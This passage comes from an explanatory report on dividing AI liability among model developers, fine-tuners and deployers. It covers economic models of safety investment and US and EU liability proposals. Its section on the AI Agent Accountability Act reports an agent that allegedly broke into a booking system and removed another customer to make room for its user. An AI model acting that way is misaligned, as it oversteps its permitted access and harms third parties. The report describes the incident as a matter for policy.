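Standard contracts may make matters worse. If the fine-tuner indemnifies the developer against patients' claims and can pay, the developer's real share of liability falls to zero. With frictionless bargaining, as in the Coase theorem, the fine-tuner would then pay the developer to install the safeguard. But if the fine-tuner can't check the developer's work, the indemnity removes the developer's incentive to take care.

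Coase also noted that one company can replace a set of bargains with a management decision. A business that trained the model, fine-tuned it and ran the clinic would bear the whole loss, so it would want all three safeguards. Liability therefore gives firms some reason to merge when contracts work badly, though running such different activities in one organisation also has costs.

### How much people use AI

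Even perfect care leaves some risk, so more use means more injuries. Negligence and strict liability differ here mainly in whether the product's price includes the cost of that remaining harm. *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (Shavell, 1980) gives the example of taxis. Under negligence, drivers who take proper care owe nothing to the pedestrians they hit, so fares leave out the cost of those accidents and people take too many taxis. Under strict liability, fares would rise and people would take fewer rides.

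Suppose all three firms have installed their original safeguards, which cost $22 per patient and leave an expected harm of $51 per patient. In a competitive market, negligence would add $22 to the price, while strict liability would add $73 because the firms would also pay for the remaining harm. A person who is unaware of the risk and values the assistant at $60 more than its other costs would buy it under negligence but not under strict liability. That purchase would create a net loss of $13.

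A patient who understood the risk would take the $51 into account without any legal incentive. Shavell therefore finds that negligence leads customers to buy the right amount if they judge the risk correctly. A person in crisis may be unable to judge it correctly. When the likely victims are strangers, such as people whom criminals defraud with a cloned voice, the user has no financial reason to consider their losses.

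Strict liability can also discourage useful products. If each patient's use of the assistant saved the health system $30 and the firms received none of it, the purchase would be worth $90 in total and cost $73. The patient, who values it at $60, would still not buy it. Ramakrishnan prefers negligence for foundation models partly because it takes more account of benefits to others.

How liability is divided between firms affects who pays the higher price. Suppose the developer bears 42% of the remaining harm and recovers it by charging all its customers slightly more. Customers who use the model to write software would then pay for some of the mental-health assistant's risk, and the assistant's own price would include only about $30 of the $51. Shifting more of the loss downstream would make the assistant's price reflect more of its risk, but could reduce the developer's share below the 40%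 it needs to have an incentive to install its safeguard. The developer could avoid this conflict by charging more for risky uses, if it knew which customers the risk came from.

Li and colleagues recommend strict liability for developers because they know the most about the design and can spread losses through their prices. For most operators, including businesses like the clinic, they prefer fault-based liability, because strict liability would discourage useful activity without much gain in safety. They make an exception for especially dangerous uses.

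This division is reasonable when there is one developer and one user. It is less helpful for a chain, because the fine-tuner also helps to develop the system. If the fine-tuner and the foundation model's developer are both strictly liable, they still have to share the loss, and each may take too little care.

### Searching for risks and disclosing them

The examples so far assume that firms know which safeguards are available. Often firms have to discover them, and a share of liability large enough to make a firm use a safeguard it already knows about may be too small to make it search for new ones.

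Suppose the developer could spend $0.2 million on a study with a one-in-four chance of finding the $1.2 million safeguard. The study is worth doing for society because its expected benefit is a quarter of the safeguard's $1.8 million net benefit, or $0.45 million. With a 42% share of liability, the developer would gain only $0.06 million from finding the safeguard, so its expected benefit from the study would be $0.015 million, less than the study's cost. The developer would need a share above about 67% to have a financial reason to pay for the study.

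A negligence rule does not automatically give developers enough incentive to research new safeguards. A court can't easily blame a developer for leaving out a safeguard that nobody has discovered. It would have to find that the developer was careless not to do the research, which requires some idea of what the research would have revealed.

Sharkey is more optimistic, and calls product liability "information-forcing". She compares AI with prescription drugs, where new dangers can emerge after regulators approve a drug and many more people take it. The threat of lawsuits gives drug companies a reason to keep monitoring their products and to report what they find, which regulators can use to improve their rules. Sharkey would use liability the same way for AI while governments still know too little to write good safety standards.

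Ramakrishnan expects the opposite from developers, because their research can become evidence against them. Both effects are plausible, but drug companies already have legal duties to run trials, monitor side effects and update their labels, and plaintiffs can use the resulting records. An AI developer without similar duties has more freedom to avoid creating such records.

Strict liability removes one reason for a firm to stay ignorant of a danger, since it has to pay whether or not it knew. But the firm still has an incentive to keep its findings private, because published results can help patients prove that the model was defective. Under a fault-based division, a developer may gain by warning its fine-tuners, since a jury is likely to blame a fine-tuner that ignored the warning. This encourages developers to inform their customers more than the public, so patients and outside researchers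 may never see the results.

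## Economic models of safety investment in AI supply chains

Firms' safety decisions depend on one another, although the calculations so far have treated their safeguards as independent. The developer trains its model first, and a fine-tuner then decides how much more safety work to do. A developer that expects its customers to fix a problem has less reason to fix it itself. Recent economic models of this sequence differ on whether rules aimed at downstream firms can make products less safe.

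### A game between a developer and a fine-tuner

Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, study a developer and a "domain specialist" that adapts its model, such as the fine-tuner in the mental-health example. In the simplest version, safety is a single number that starts at zero. The game has four steps:

1. A regulator announces a minimum level of safety, or floor, for the developer, the fine-tuner, both or neither.
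2. The two firms agree how to share the product's revenue.
3. The developer raises safety to a level of its choice.
4. The fine-tuner raises it further, and the product goes on sale.

Either firm can walk away, in which case both earn nothing. The penalties for falling below a floor are severe enough that no firm risks them.

Let β₀ be the level of safety the developer reaches and β₁ the level of the finished product. Safer products earn more, so revenue is *r* × β₁. The developer receives a fraction δ of it:

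developer's profit = δ*r*β₁ − c₀β₀²

fine-tuner's profit = (1 − δ)*r*β₁ − c₁(β₁ − β₀)²

The constants c₀ and c₁ measure how expensive safety is for each firm. Because the costs are quadratic, each further improvement costs a firm more than the last.

Nobody in this game is injured or pays damages. The firms value safety only for the revenue it brings, and the law only sets a minimum level of safety. The results are therefore about minimum standards and don't directly show how courts should divide damages between firms. The closest equivalent in tort law is a negligence standard that applies to only one of the two firms.

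The simplest case sets *r*, c₀ and c₁ to 1 and splits revenue equally. Without a rule, the fine-tuner adds 0.25 to the product's safety, because any further safety would cost it more than its half of the extra revenue. It adds the same amount however much the developer has added. The developer makes a similar calculation and also adds 0.25, so the product's safety reaches 0.50.

A safety floor of 0.49 on the fine-tuner alone causes the developer to stop investing in safety, even though the product already exceeded 0.49 without the floor. The fine-tuner must now reach 0.49 even if the developer does nothing, so the developer leaves all the safety investment to the fine-tuner and still collects half the revenue.

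| Floors | Developer reaches | Finished product | Developer's profit | Fine-tuner's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| 0.49 for the fine-tuner | 0 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| 0.38 for the fine-tuner | 0 | 0.38 | 0.190 | 0.046 |
| 0.50 for the developer, 1 for the fine-tuner | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

The third row shows that a floor can lower safety by more than the drop from 0.50 to 0.49. With an equal split, the developer prefers to invest nothing under any floor from just above 0.375 to just below 0.50, and the product then only meets the floor. A floor of 0.38 therefore lowers the product's safety by almost a quarter.

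These figures assume that the firms keep the equal split after the regulator acts. In Laufer and colleagues' proof, the firms bargain again and choose the split that maximizes their combined profit. The developer then takes 87.75% of the revenue and invests 0.245, and the fine-tuner brings the product to 0.49 and makes no profit. A real fine-tuner seems unlikely to accept that bargain, but simulations with other standard bargaining rules also produced backfiring.

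The general theorem covers every version of this one-number game with squared costs in which both firms receive some revenue. In every such game, some minimum safety requirement on the fine-tuner, set below the level of safety the firms would have reached without it, makes the product less safe. A requirement at or above that level cannot reduce safety. The range of harmful requirements is wider when the developer takes a larger share of the revenue.

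#### Why two floors can help both firms

In the last row of the table, both firms earn more and the product is twice as safe. The team problem keeps them from reaching this result voluntarily. If the developer invested 0.50 first, the fine-tuner could stop at 0.75 and earn 0.313 instead of 0.250. The developer expects this and invests less. Floors on both firms let each rely on the other to invest.

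Laufer and colleagues suggest that this may help explain why some companies ask for regulation. That is plausible, although a large company may also want rules that smaller rivals can't afford to follow.

In a second version of the game, the firms can also invest in the product's performance. Across 49,686 simulated games, the safety floor again backfired when it was slightly below the unregulated level of safety and applied mainly to the fine-tuner. The same pair of floors, 0.50 and 1, produced the highest combined profit.

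#### Damages instead of a floor

Laufer and colleagues do not analyse damages, but their equations suggest that damages would work differently. Suppose the fine-tuner pays damages of 0.2 for each unit by which the product's safety falls short of 1. Each unit of safety is then worth 0.7 to the fine-tuner instead of 0.5, so it adds 0.35. The developer still invests 0.25, because any cut would reduce the product's safety and therefore its revenue. The product's total safety is then 0.60.

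If the two firms share the same damages equally, each adds 0.30, and the product again reaches 0.60 at a slightly lower combined cost. When one firm can add safety more cheaply, placing more of the damages on that firm produces a safer product. This calculation holds the revenue split fixed and assumes both firms can pay, but it is a reason not to treat the backfiring theorem as an argument against downstream liability.

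### Competing firms and negotiated fees

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one developer that serves several competing downstream firms. The developer first decides how much to invest in safety. Each firm then negotiates an access fee, decides how much safety training to add, and finally chooses how much to produce.

Safety investment means collecting data and training on it. If the developer collects *n* units of data and a downstream firm collects *k*, the firm's cost per unit of output is:

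cost = *a* + *b* / (*k* + *n*^ρ)^β

Here *a* covers ordinary production and the accidents that would remain after perfect training. The second term covers the accidents that more data can prevent, and β determines how quickly those accidents decline as data increase. The exponent ρ is between 0 and 1 because the developer's general data are less useful for a particular task than the firm's own. In the main version of the model, only the downstream firms bear the cost of accidents, through lost reputation or penalties.

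Each unit of data costs a downstream firm the same amount, so the firm keeps buying until the next unit would save less than it costs. This gives every firm a fixed target, so if the developer does less, the firm buys more data to reach it.

As a result, a safety floor for downstream firms has no effect if it is below the level they already target. If it is above that level, they aim for the floor instead, and the developer invests at least as much as before. A very strict floor may lead some firms to stop using AI, or the developer to leave the market.

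#### Who underinvests

The developer can still invest too little in safety. A safer model saves customers money, so the developer can charge them higher fees, but it captures only part of the saving when negotiating those fees.

In one example, ten downstream firms each have a target of 8. A unit of data costs 1, ρ is ½, and a fixed subscription gives the developer half of what each customer saves.

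| | Developer's data | Value to each firm | Each firm adds | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market outcome | 6.25 | 2.5 | 5.5 | 60.25 |
| Cheapest way to reach the target | 25 | 5 | 3 | 54 |

The total costs leave out the developer's first unit, which represents the safety the model already had. The ten products are equally safe in both rows, so the developer's underinvestment does not put users at greater risk. It does waste money, because ten firms separately do work that the developer could have done once.

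Safety can suffer when the developer's model is good enough that customers add nothing, because the developer alone then sets the final safety level. The developer is most likely to set that level lower than is best for the industry when it has little bargaining power or its customers barely compete with one another.

Tsoy finds that downstream firms, by contrast, tend to invest more in safety than would maximise the whole industry's profit, because a firm with lower accident costs takes business from its rivals. Under strong competition, they also invest more than would maximise profits and consumers' ordinary benefits combined. In the formula, this second result requires at least eight firms if each firm's product is a half-substitute for the others.

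That does not mean clinics would make mental-health assistants too safe, because the main welfare measure leaves out direct harm to consumers. When Tsoy includes it in an appendix, the ideal level of investment rises if training can prevent most of the harm.

### Why the two models disagree

| | Laufer and colleagues | Tsoy |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's payment | A share of revenue, agreed before it invests | A fee, negotiated after it invests |
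| Cost of safety to the downstream firm | Rises with each improvement the firm makes | The same for each unit of data |
| Downstream response if the developer does less | Adds the same amount, so the product is less safe | Adds more, up to its target |
| Effect of a weak floor on downstream firms | Can reduce safety | None |

The third row explains most of the disagreement. In the first model, a developer that cuts its investment normally gets a less safe product and less revenue, which discourages the cut. A floor removes that penalty by forcing the fine-tuner to make up the shortfall. In Tsoy's model, downstream firms always make up the shortfall, so a weak floor gives the developer no new opportunity to cut back.

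The payment terms reinforce this. A developer with a revenue share agreed in advance keeps its percentage even if it leaves all the safety work to the fine-tuner, whereas under Tsoy's fees, a developer that does less has a less valuable model to sell when negotiations begin.

Neither assumption fits every kind of safety work. A fine-tuner that can cheaply collect more examples of crisis conversations may behave as Tsoy describes, but one that must repair a flaw deep in the developer's model probably faces steeply rising costs, as in the first economic model. A regulator worried that regulation could backfire would therefore want to know whether fine-tuners make up for weaknesses in the models they buy.

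Both models also assume that the downstream firm can add safety or leave it unchanged, but not reduce it. This is an important omission, because ordinary fine-tuning often weakened a model's refusals in experiments by Cao and colleagues. Part of a developer's safety investment may then be wasted, and the developer may do best to spend its money on safeguards that survive later training.

### When developers pass liability on

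In an appendix, Tsoy models the developer as liable for accidents too. The result depends on whether the law redistributes existing liability or adds to it.

If the law moves part of the existing liability upstream and changes nothing else, the developer raises its fee by the amount it expects to pay in damages. Economists call this pass-through. Suppose a downstream firm expects to pay $50 in damages for each patient, and a new rule moves $20 of that to the developer. The firm now expects to pay $30 in damages and pays $20 more in fees. Its profit, the developer's profit and both firms' safety investments stay the same.

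Like Coase's argument about bargaining, this result holds only under favourable conditions. Fees must rise with use, and the two firms must negotiate the downstream firm's safety work as well as the price. Tsoy adds the second condition because a liable developer wants its customers to take a minimum amount of care.

Without that agreement, the downstream firm would consider only the damages it still has to pay. In Tsoy's formula with β = 1, moving 40% of the preventable accident costs to the developer would lower the firm's safety target by about 23%. The developer might compensate by investing more, but its general data are less useful for the task. A developer that serves thousands of customers on standard terms can hardly negotiate a safety programme with each one.

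A developer that gives away its weights cannot pass on its liability costs through a fee, so assigning it a new share of liability could affect whether it releases the model at all. A higher fee also does not help if the downstream firm was judgment-proof, because the developer then takes on a cost that the firm would never have paid, and the price rises to reflect that cost for the first time.

New liability has two opposing effects on safety investment. It makes preventable accidents more expensive, which encourages investment. It also makes the product less profitable, so firms sell less of it and gain less from each improvement. In the model, the incentive to invest grows with this product:

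(highest price a buyer would pay − unavoidable costs) × cost of preventable accidents

Suppose the highest price is $1 and unavoidable costs are 50 cents, which leaves a margin of 50 cents. If new liability only raises the cost of preventable accidents by 20%, the margin multiplied by that cost also rises by 20%. If it also adds 10 cents for accidents that no training could prevent, the margin falls to 40 cents and the result is 4% lower than before the new liability. This supports rules that charge developers for failures they could have avoided, such as negligence or a test based on a reasonable alternative design. The argument is weaker when the remaining accidents are so harmful that society would want less of the product anyway.

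When customers can switch to a free open-weight model, they pay the developer less. In Tsoy's analysis, however, neither side changes its safety work as long as the customers keep using the developer's model. Customers who do switch lose the benefit of the developer's safety investment, but their products become less safe only if the developer would have exceeded the safety target the customers set for themselves.

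### Whether the developer or the expert should pay for hallucinations

The models above leave out the person who decides whether to trust an AI's answer. *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations* (De Chiara, Manna and Singh, 2026) compares making the developer liable for hallucinations (confident but false outputs) with making the professional user liable.

In the model, an expert such as a doctor chooses between a safe option and a risky one. The risky option is valuable if conditions are good but injures the patient if they are bad. The AI recommends one of the two, but when it hallucinates, its recommendation is no better than chance. The expert can pay to check the answer, which reveals some hallucinations but not all. If the patient is harmed, the expert loses reputation regardless of who pays the damages. The developer can invest in making the system more reliable, but buyers cannot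 see how much it has invested.

If the expert is liable, they make the right decisions about when to check the AI and when to follow it, for a given level of reliability. But the developer invests nothing in reliability, because it pays no damages and can't charge buyers for an improvement they can't observe. If the developer is liable instead, it has a reason to invest, but the expert may be less careful because they can pass the blame to the developer after following the AI's recommendation.

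Expert liability can be better overall only under these conditions:

- checking is worth its cost to society;
- the AI's baseline reliability is in a middle range, where a liable expert would use it and check its answers.

Above some level of baseline reliability, developer liability is always better. One of the paper's graphs shows this pattern for a treatment worth 4 to the expert. In 30% of cases, the treatment causes harm of 20, plus a reputational loss of 4 for the expert. A check costs 0.2 and catches 80% of hallucinations.

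| Baseline chance that the AI is not hallucinating | What a liable expert does | Better rule |
|---|---|---|
| Below about 14% | Does not use the AI | No difference, because nobody uses it |
| About 14–65% | Checks favourable recommendations | Expert liability |
| About 65–89% | Checks favourable recommendations | Developer liability |
| Above about 89% | Follows them without checking | Developer liability |

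"Better" here means a higher combined profit for the developer and expert. Because the damages fully compensate victims, that total also measures social welfare. In the third row, developer liability is better even though it stops the expert from checking, because the improvement in the system is worth more than the checking.

The best rule may therefore change as AI improves, but how reliable the AI must be depends on the potential harm. If the harm in this example were 100 instead of 20, a liable expert would keep checking until the AI was about 99% reliable. A system that needs little supervision for routine questions may need more in crisis care.

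Several other results depend on the setting:

- *Low-risk activities.* If the risky option is worth taking even without advice, the expert behaves efficiently under both rules. Only developer liability encourages investment, so it is always better.
- *Strong concern for reputation.* If the expected loss of reputation alone exceeds the treatment's value, developer liability can make an expert too cautious. The expert may avoid a useful AI, knowing that they would not bother to check it and that a bad result would still damage their name.
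- *Better checking.* An expert who becomes better at catching errors can lead a liable developer to choose an inefficiently low level of reliability, since fewer of its mistakes result in damages.

De Chiara and colleagues also consider making the developer liable only if the expert checked the answer. This rule encourages checking, sometimes more than is worthwhile, and leaves fewer cases in which full expert liability is best. But a court can apply it only if it can tell whether the expert checked and, in some cases, what the check revealed. Dividing the damages between the two gives part of each benefit, since a larger share for the expert improves checking and a larger share for the developer improves the AI.

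If experts can observe an AI system's true reliability before buying it, holding them liable achieves the best possible outcome, because they pay more for a more reliable system and the developer invests to earn the higher price. Credible independent tests of the system on the expert's own task could therefore weaken the argument for developer liability.

The model has only two firms, both able to pay damages in full, and the developer has no competitors. It fits a clinic whose staff consult an AI before treating a patient, but fits less well when the patient talks to the AI directly and acts on its advice without a clinician seeing it first.

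### Users who trust AI too much

*Advisory algorithms, automation bias and liability rules* (Obidzinski and Oytana, 2025) reaches a similar result. In the model, a manufacturer chooses how accurate to make an AI and sells it to a user, who decides how much effort to put into judging whether a risky decision would be beneficial. If the user judges the AI's accuracy without bias, making the user fully liable gives both of them the right incentives. The user's willingness to pay reflects the AI's accuracy, so the manufacturer gains from every worthwhile improvement.

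The result changes when users overestimate an AI's accuracy, a form of automation bias. A user who thinks an AI is wrong 10% of the time, when it is wrong 20% of the time, sees half the true benefit of careful judgment. If the burden of each extra unit of effort rises in proportion to the effort already made, the user makes half as much effort.

When users overestimate an AI's accuracy, the manufacturer may invest too much or too little in improving it. Suppose the AI's accuracy rises from 80% to 85%. If the user's estimate rises from 90% to 97%, the user will pay for seven points of improvement and receive five, so the manufacturer invests too much. If the estimate rises only from 90% to 92%, the manufacturer invests too little.

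Moving some liability to the manufacturer can then be an improvement, but not always. Its direct effect is to make the user even less careful, because the user has less to lose. It helps only if other effects are large enough to outweigh this:

- If the user's estimate rises faster than true accuracy, a larger manufacturer share reduces the excessive investment. The less accurate AI also gives the user more reason to think carefully.
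- If the estimate rises more slowly, a larger manufacturer share may increase accuracy or reduce it. More accuracy makes the user less careful, and a liable manufacturer takes that into account.

Automation bias is therefore a weaker argument for developer liability than it first appears. A court would need to know how strongly users overrate the AI and how their trust changes when the AI improves. Obidzinski and Oytana acknowledge that both probably vary by product. They also point out that a minimum accuracy standard would not help where the manufacturer already invests too much.

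The model fixes how the user responds to the AI's recommendation. The user always chooses the safe option if the AI recommends it, and otherwise takes the risk unless their own judgment reveals bad news. A real clinician could overrule the AI in either direction, which might change the effects of liability.

### What the models have not yet shown on data

None of these four papers tests its predictions on data from AI markets. Laufer and colleagues simulate their own game, while the other three rely on mathematical analysis. Tsoy bases the relationship between data and accidents on published research on how AI errors decline with more training data, but does not measure any company's safety spending or fees.

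The closest evidence is on whether people trust AI too much, and it is mixed. Obidzinski and Oytana cite one study in which managers relied too much on AI advice, another in which radiologists used it too little, and a third in which child-protection workers showed no significant bias in either direction. If a clinic's staff resemble the radiologists, a rule meant to correct excessive trust would address the wrong problem.

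Researchers could test some of the other predictions. To look for backfiring, they could run the same safety tests on developers' original models before and after a government imposes a standard on downstream firms alone. To measure pass-through, they could compare access fees before and after a change in upstream liability. The EU's Product Liability Directive may allow this comparison, because member states are adopting it at different times. But a developer that charges one worldwide price would spread the cost over all its customers, so the effect on European fees could be too small to detect.

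## Statutes and proposals that assign liability by layer

No U.S. federal statute yet divides damages between a model's developer and the firms downstream. Some members of Congress want to hold both liable. Other proposals would protect developers, make one firm pay for the whole chain, or stop developers from shifting liability to their customers by contract. The proposals differ in who pays the injured person first, who can recover the money afterwards, and which firm has little reason to take care.

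Since January 2026, California law has barred defendants that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. The law covers every layer but leaves other defences in place, including the fault of other parties, so a California jury would still divide the patient's $10 million under the state's ordinary rules.

### The AI LEAD Act

The most detailed American proposal is the *AI LEAD Act*, which Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced in September 2025. It would treat AI systems as products and let injured people sue in federal court. A developer would be liable for careless design, inadequate warnings or a broken promise about the product, and strictly liable for a defect that made the product unreasonably dangerous. Claimants could also recover for financial loss and some emotional distress, which negligence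 law rarely covers.

The developer normally pays. A deployer is liable as a developer only if it substantially modifies the system or intentionally misuses it. If it did neither, the court must dismiss it on request, provided that the developer is in the case and can pay. Suppose the clinic gives patients the developer's model directly, without a fine-tuner:

| What happened | Who owes the patient under the bill | Who can recover from whom |
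|---|---|---|
| The model was defective, and the clinic used it as intended | The developer | No claim needed |
| The same, but the developer is bankrupt or outside the court's jurisdiction | The clinic, for as much as the developer would have owed | The clinic from the developer, including legal costs |
| The model was defective, and the clinic also made an unauthorised change that added to the danger | Both | The clinic from the developer, for the developer's portion |
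| The model was sound, but the clinic left patients in crisis unsupervised | Probably nobody, though state negligence law still applies | Depends on state law |

The second row gives the patient someone to sue when the developer is out of reach, and gives clinics a reason to choose suppliers that can pay. It could also ruin a small clinic that used a foreign developer's free model and could not have found the flaw. The bill would require foreign developers to appoint an American agent to receive lawsuits, which would make them easier to sue but would not ensure that they pay.

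The third row depends on a confusing sentence, under which each firm may be "jointly and severally liable for the portion of harm" that its own conduct caused. Joint and several liability normally makes each firm liable for the whole sum. Suppose the developer caused $4 million of the harm and the clinic, which has only $1 million, caused $6 million. The patient would receive $5 million if the court limited each firm's liability to its own portion, and $10 million if it held each firm liable for the whole sum.

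The bill is poorly suited to a chain of three firms. Its definition of design includes fine-tuning, so the fine-tuner looks like a second developer, but the bill has no rule for dividing damages between two developers. A court might instead treat the fine-tuner as a deployer, liable only for a substantial modification, which excludes any change that the developer authorised or could reasonably have anticipated. A fine-tuner that used the developer's own service could therefore ask the court to dismiss the claim against it, even if its training data caused the danger. If the original model was sound, the developer might not be liable either, and the patient would have to rely on state law.

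The bill weakens deployers' incentive to take care the most, because it does not make them liable for ordinary carelessness. State law would fill much of this gap, since the bill overrides only state rules that conflict with it and lets states give stronger protection. But the patient might then have a federal claim against the developer and a state claim against the clinic, with no common rule for dividing the loss.

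The bill would also void contract terms between developers and deployers that waive rights or unreasonably limit liability. That could void the liability caps of 12 months' fees in Anthropic's and OpenAI's terms, and perhaps their arbitration clauses. The effect on indemnities is less clear. A clinic could argue that an indemnity reduces the developer's liability to nothing. The developer could reply that the patient can still sue it, and that the clause only determines who ultimately pays.

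Supporters of the bill include the American Association for Justice, a trial lawyers' group. In the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Durbin, Hawley Introduce Bill Allowing Victims to Sue AI Companies*, its chief executive welcomed the bill because victims could go before a judge and jury, as they can with any other product. Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025) argues that the bill would set back American AI and the economy. Opponents also fear that unclear liability could deter start-ups, according to UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product*.

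The concern about small firms is justified. The bill has no exemption for them or for free models, and anyone who designs an AI system for others to use counts as a developer. A volunteer who released model weights could be strictly liable, whereas the EU's Product Liability Directive exempts non-commercial open-source software. Strict liability may even be easier to prove than negligence, because the drafters required a reasonable alternative design only for the negligence claim.

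The National Law Review notes that the bill could also raise due process and fairness concerns because it would apply to lawsuits filed after enactment even if the harm occurred before. Liability for past conduct compensates victims but cannot change how careful firms were.

In late August 2026, PolicyRisk's tracking page, *AI LEAD Act*, still listed the bill as introduced, and it does not appear to have advanced since. It will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first. Durbin is retiring from the Senate, so Hawley would need a new partner to reintroduce it.

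### Makers and users of AI agents

At a hearing on 30 September 2026, senators from both parties called for civil and criminal liability for the makers and users of advanced AI models, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*. Their immediate concern was hacking by AI agents, after companies had disclosed several incidents. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) describes a plan Senator Hawley promoted at the hearing to hold developers liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment.

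The next day Hawley and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, announced the AI Agent Accountability Act, which would amend the main federal law against hacking. A Chinese-language report by 葉 (2026), *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*, sets out separate tests for the two layers:

- An operator is liable if it knows that its agent will recklessly cause hacking damage or loss.
- A developer is liable if it knew or should have known that its agent could hack, and failed to put reasonable safeguards in place.

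The bill's test for developers is close to negligence, while its test for operators requires knowledge. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) describes a case where the difference would matter. An Australian user wanted a place in a fully booked exercise class, and his agent allegedly broke into the booking software and removed another customer to make room. If American law applied, the developer could be liable under the bill, but the user probably would not be, because he did not know what the agent would do.

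This division makes sense for consumers, who cannot test an agent's hacking ability. It is less suitable for a company that gives an agent access to its systems without checking what the agent can do, because ignorance would protect that company too. Summaries of the bill do not mention how a developer and an operator would split the damages if both were liable.

The developer's test would be a significant change because the existing hacking statute, which lets victims sue over some violations, expressly bars claims for negligent software design. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, told the senators that some criminal laws are hard to apply to agents because prosecutors must prove intent. He proposed letting people sue both developers and deployers when an agent commits a cyberattack, with strict liability for death or serious physical injury, according to LaCasse in *US Senate subcommittee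 tackles rogue AI risks, accountability*. Strict liability for both layers would apply to the company that chose not to check. Congress would still need a rule for dividing the loss between developers and deployers, or each firm might take too little care.

Most of Hawley's fellow Republicans on the subcommittee were more concerned about falling behind China. It is unclear whether the bill has been formally introduced. Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, reports that it has, but Hawley's press release, carried by Targeted News Service, says only that the senators had announced it.

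In October, Democratic Representative Lori Trahan published a draft of the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). Her party then won both chambers in the November elections and is preparing bills on company liability for the new Congress, according to EconoTimes' *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (2026). President Trump could veto them.

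### Shields for developers

The White House recommended the opposite approach in March 2026, asking Congress to stop states from penalising developers when a third party uses their models unlawfully. The third party would then pay first, and the victim could not recover from the developer if "penalising" includes ordering it to pay damages. The rule would mainly affect crimes such as fraud. It might not protect the developer in the patient's case, where the fine-tuner and the clinic may have been careless without breaking any specific law.

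A developer with millions of users cannot supervise all of them, and once it releases its model's weights, it cannot supervise anyone who uses them. Congress accepted a similar argument for guns in 2005, when it barred most lawsuits against manufacturers over crimes committed with their products. The law still allows suits over defective guns and against sellers who supply a gun to someone they should know is dangerous.

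But ordinary tort law already gives developers defences based on foreseeability and superseding cause. A complete shield would therefore matter most where the developer could have foreseen the crime and prevented it at reasonable cost, and those are the cases where liability is most useful. Criminals can rarely pay, so victims would often recover nothing. A developer that hosts its model would also have less financial reason to act on repeated warnings about a customer.

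#### Overriding state law

Congress could also weaken claims by preempting, or overriding, state law. In June 2026 Trahan and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, released a draft of the Great American AI Act, which would bar states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models" (quoted in Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*). Negligence and product liability law would probably remain enforceable because they apply to every industry, but the bill might block a state statute that made AI developers liable for their customers' products. House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

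In September, Senate negotiators were discussing a federal duty of care that would require developers to design their products to prevent "catastrophic risks" (Rozen, 2026, *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*). The draft would also override state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). An injury to one patient would not count as catastrophic, so if the override extended to tort claims, the patient could lose a state remedy without gaining a federal one.

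#### Immunity with conditions

A more defensible liability shield requires something from the developer in return. *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025) compares three policies for AI agents: ordinary tort liability (the stick), immunity for developers that accept measures such as outside audits and disclosure (the carrot), and no-fault compensation (the net).

Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, introduced in June 2025, follows the second approach. It would protect developers from civil claims over errors when a professional such as a doctor uses their AI to serve a client. The developer would have to publish information about the model's design, performance and limitations, and the protection would not cover reckless conduct. The professional would pay first and could not recover from a protected developer. The bill does not appear to have advanced, and it too will lapse in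 January.

De Chiara and colleagues found that the case for developer liability weakens when experts can observe a system's reliability, which gives this proposal some support. But the published information has to describe the system's reliability in the expert's own work. The clinic could learn little from a general test score about how the model answers a patient in crisis.

An Illinois bill from 2026, SB 3444, is harder to defend. As introduced, it would shield developers of the most expensive models from liability for disasters, such as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, if they published safety and transparency reports and did not act intentionally or recklessly. A developer that published the reports could therefore carelessly fail to prevent a disaster and owe nothing. Liability deters weakly when the damage exceeds everything a company owns, and supporters could cite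 this in the bill's defense. But it is a good reason to add safety regulation while keeping the liability that remains.

A liability shield could also let developers leave safety to their customers. A weak minimum safety standard for downstream companies had that effect in the model by Laufer and colleagues, although the model did not include damages.

### One payer for the whole chain

Nuclear law makes it easy to identify who pays for an accident. Under the main international treaties, the plant's operator is strictly liable, and victims cannot sue the companies that supplied the reactor or its parts, an arrangement lawyers call channelling. The operator must carry insurance. It can recover what it pays from a supplier only if their contract expressly allows this, or from an individual who caused the damage intentionally.

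American law has a similar result, although the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 allows victims to bring claims against suppliers. The operator's insurance covers whoever is liable, and all reactor operators contribute to a shared fund for claims that exceed that insurance.

Victims benefit because they don't have to find out which company made the mistake, and one insurance policy replaces many overlapping ones. Suppliers benefit even more. India's 2010 nuclear law let operators claim against suppliers of defective equipment, and foreign reactor makers largely stayed out of the Indian market. India removed that right to claim in 2025.

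In 2019 an expert group advising the European Commission proposed comparable rules for AI. It recommended strict liability for operators of certain high-risk technologies, and distinguished a "frontend" operator, who decides how to use the technology, from a "backend" operator, who continuously defines its features and supports it. If a technology had both, the one with more control over the risk would be liable. In the mental-health example, the liable operator could be the clinic, the fine-tuner or a developer that hosts the model.

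In 2020, the European Parliament proposed a different rule that would make all operators of a high-risk system jointly and severally liable. An operator that paid could recover from the others according to their degree of control. Operators would have to carry insurance, but compensation for death or injury would be capped at €2 million, a fraction of the patient's loss. The Commission instead proposed the fault-based AI Liability Directive, which it later withdrew.

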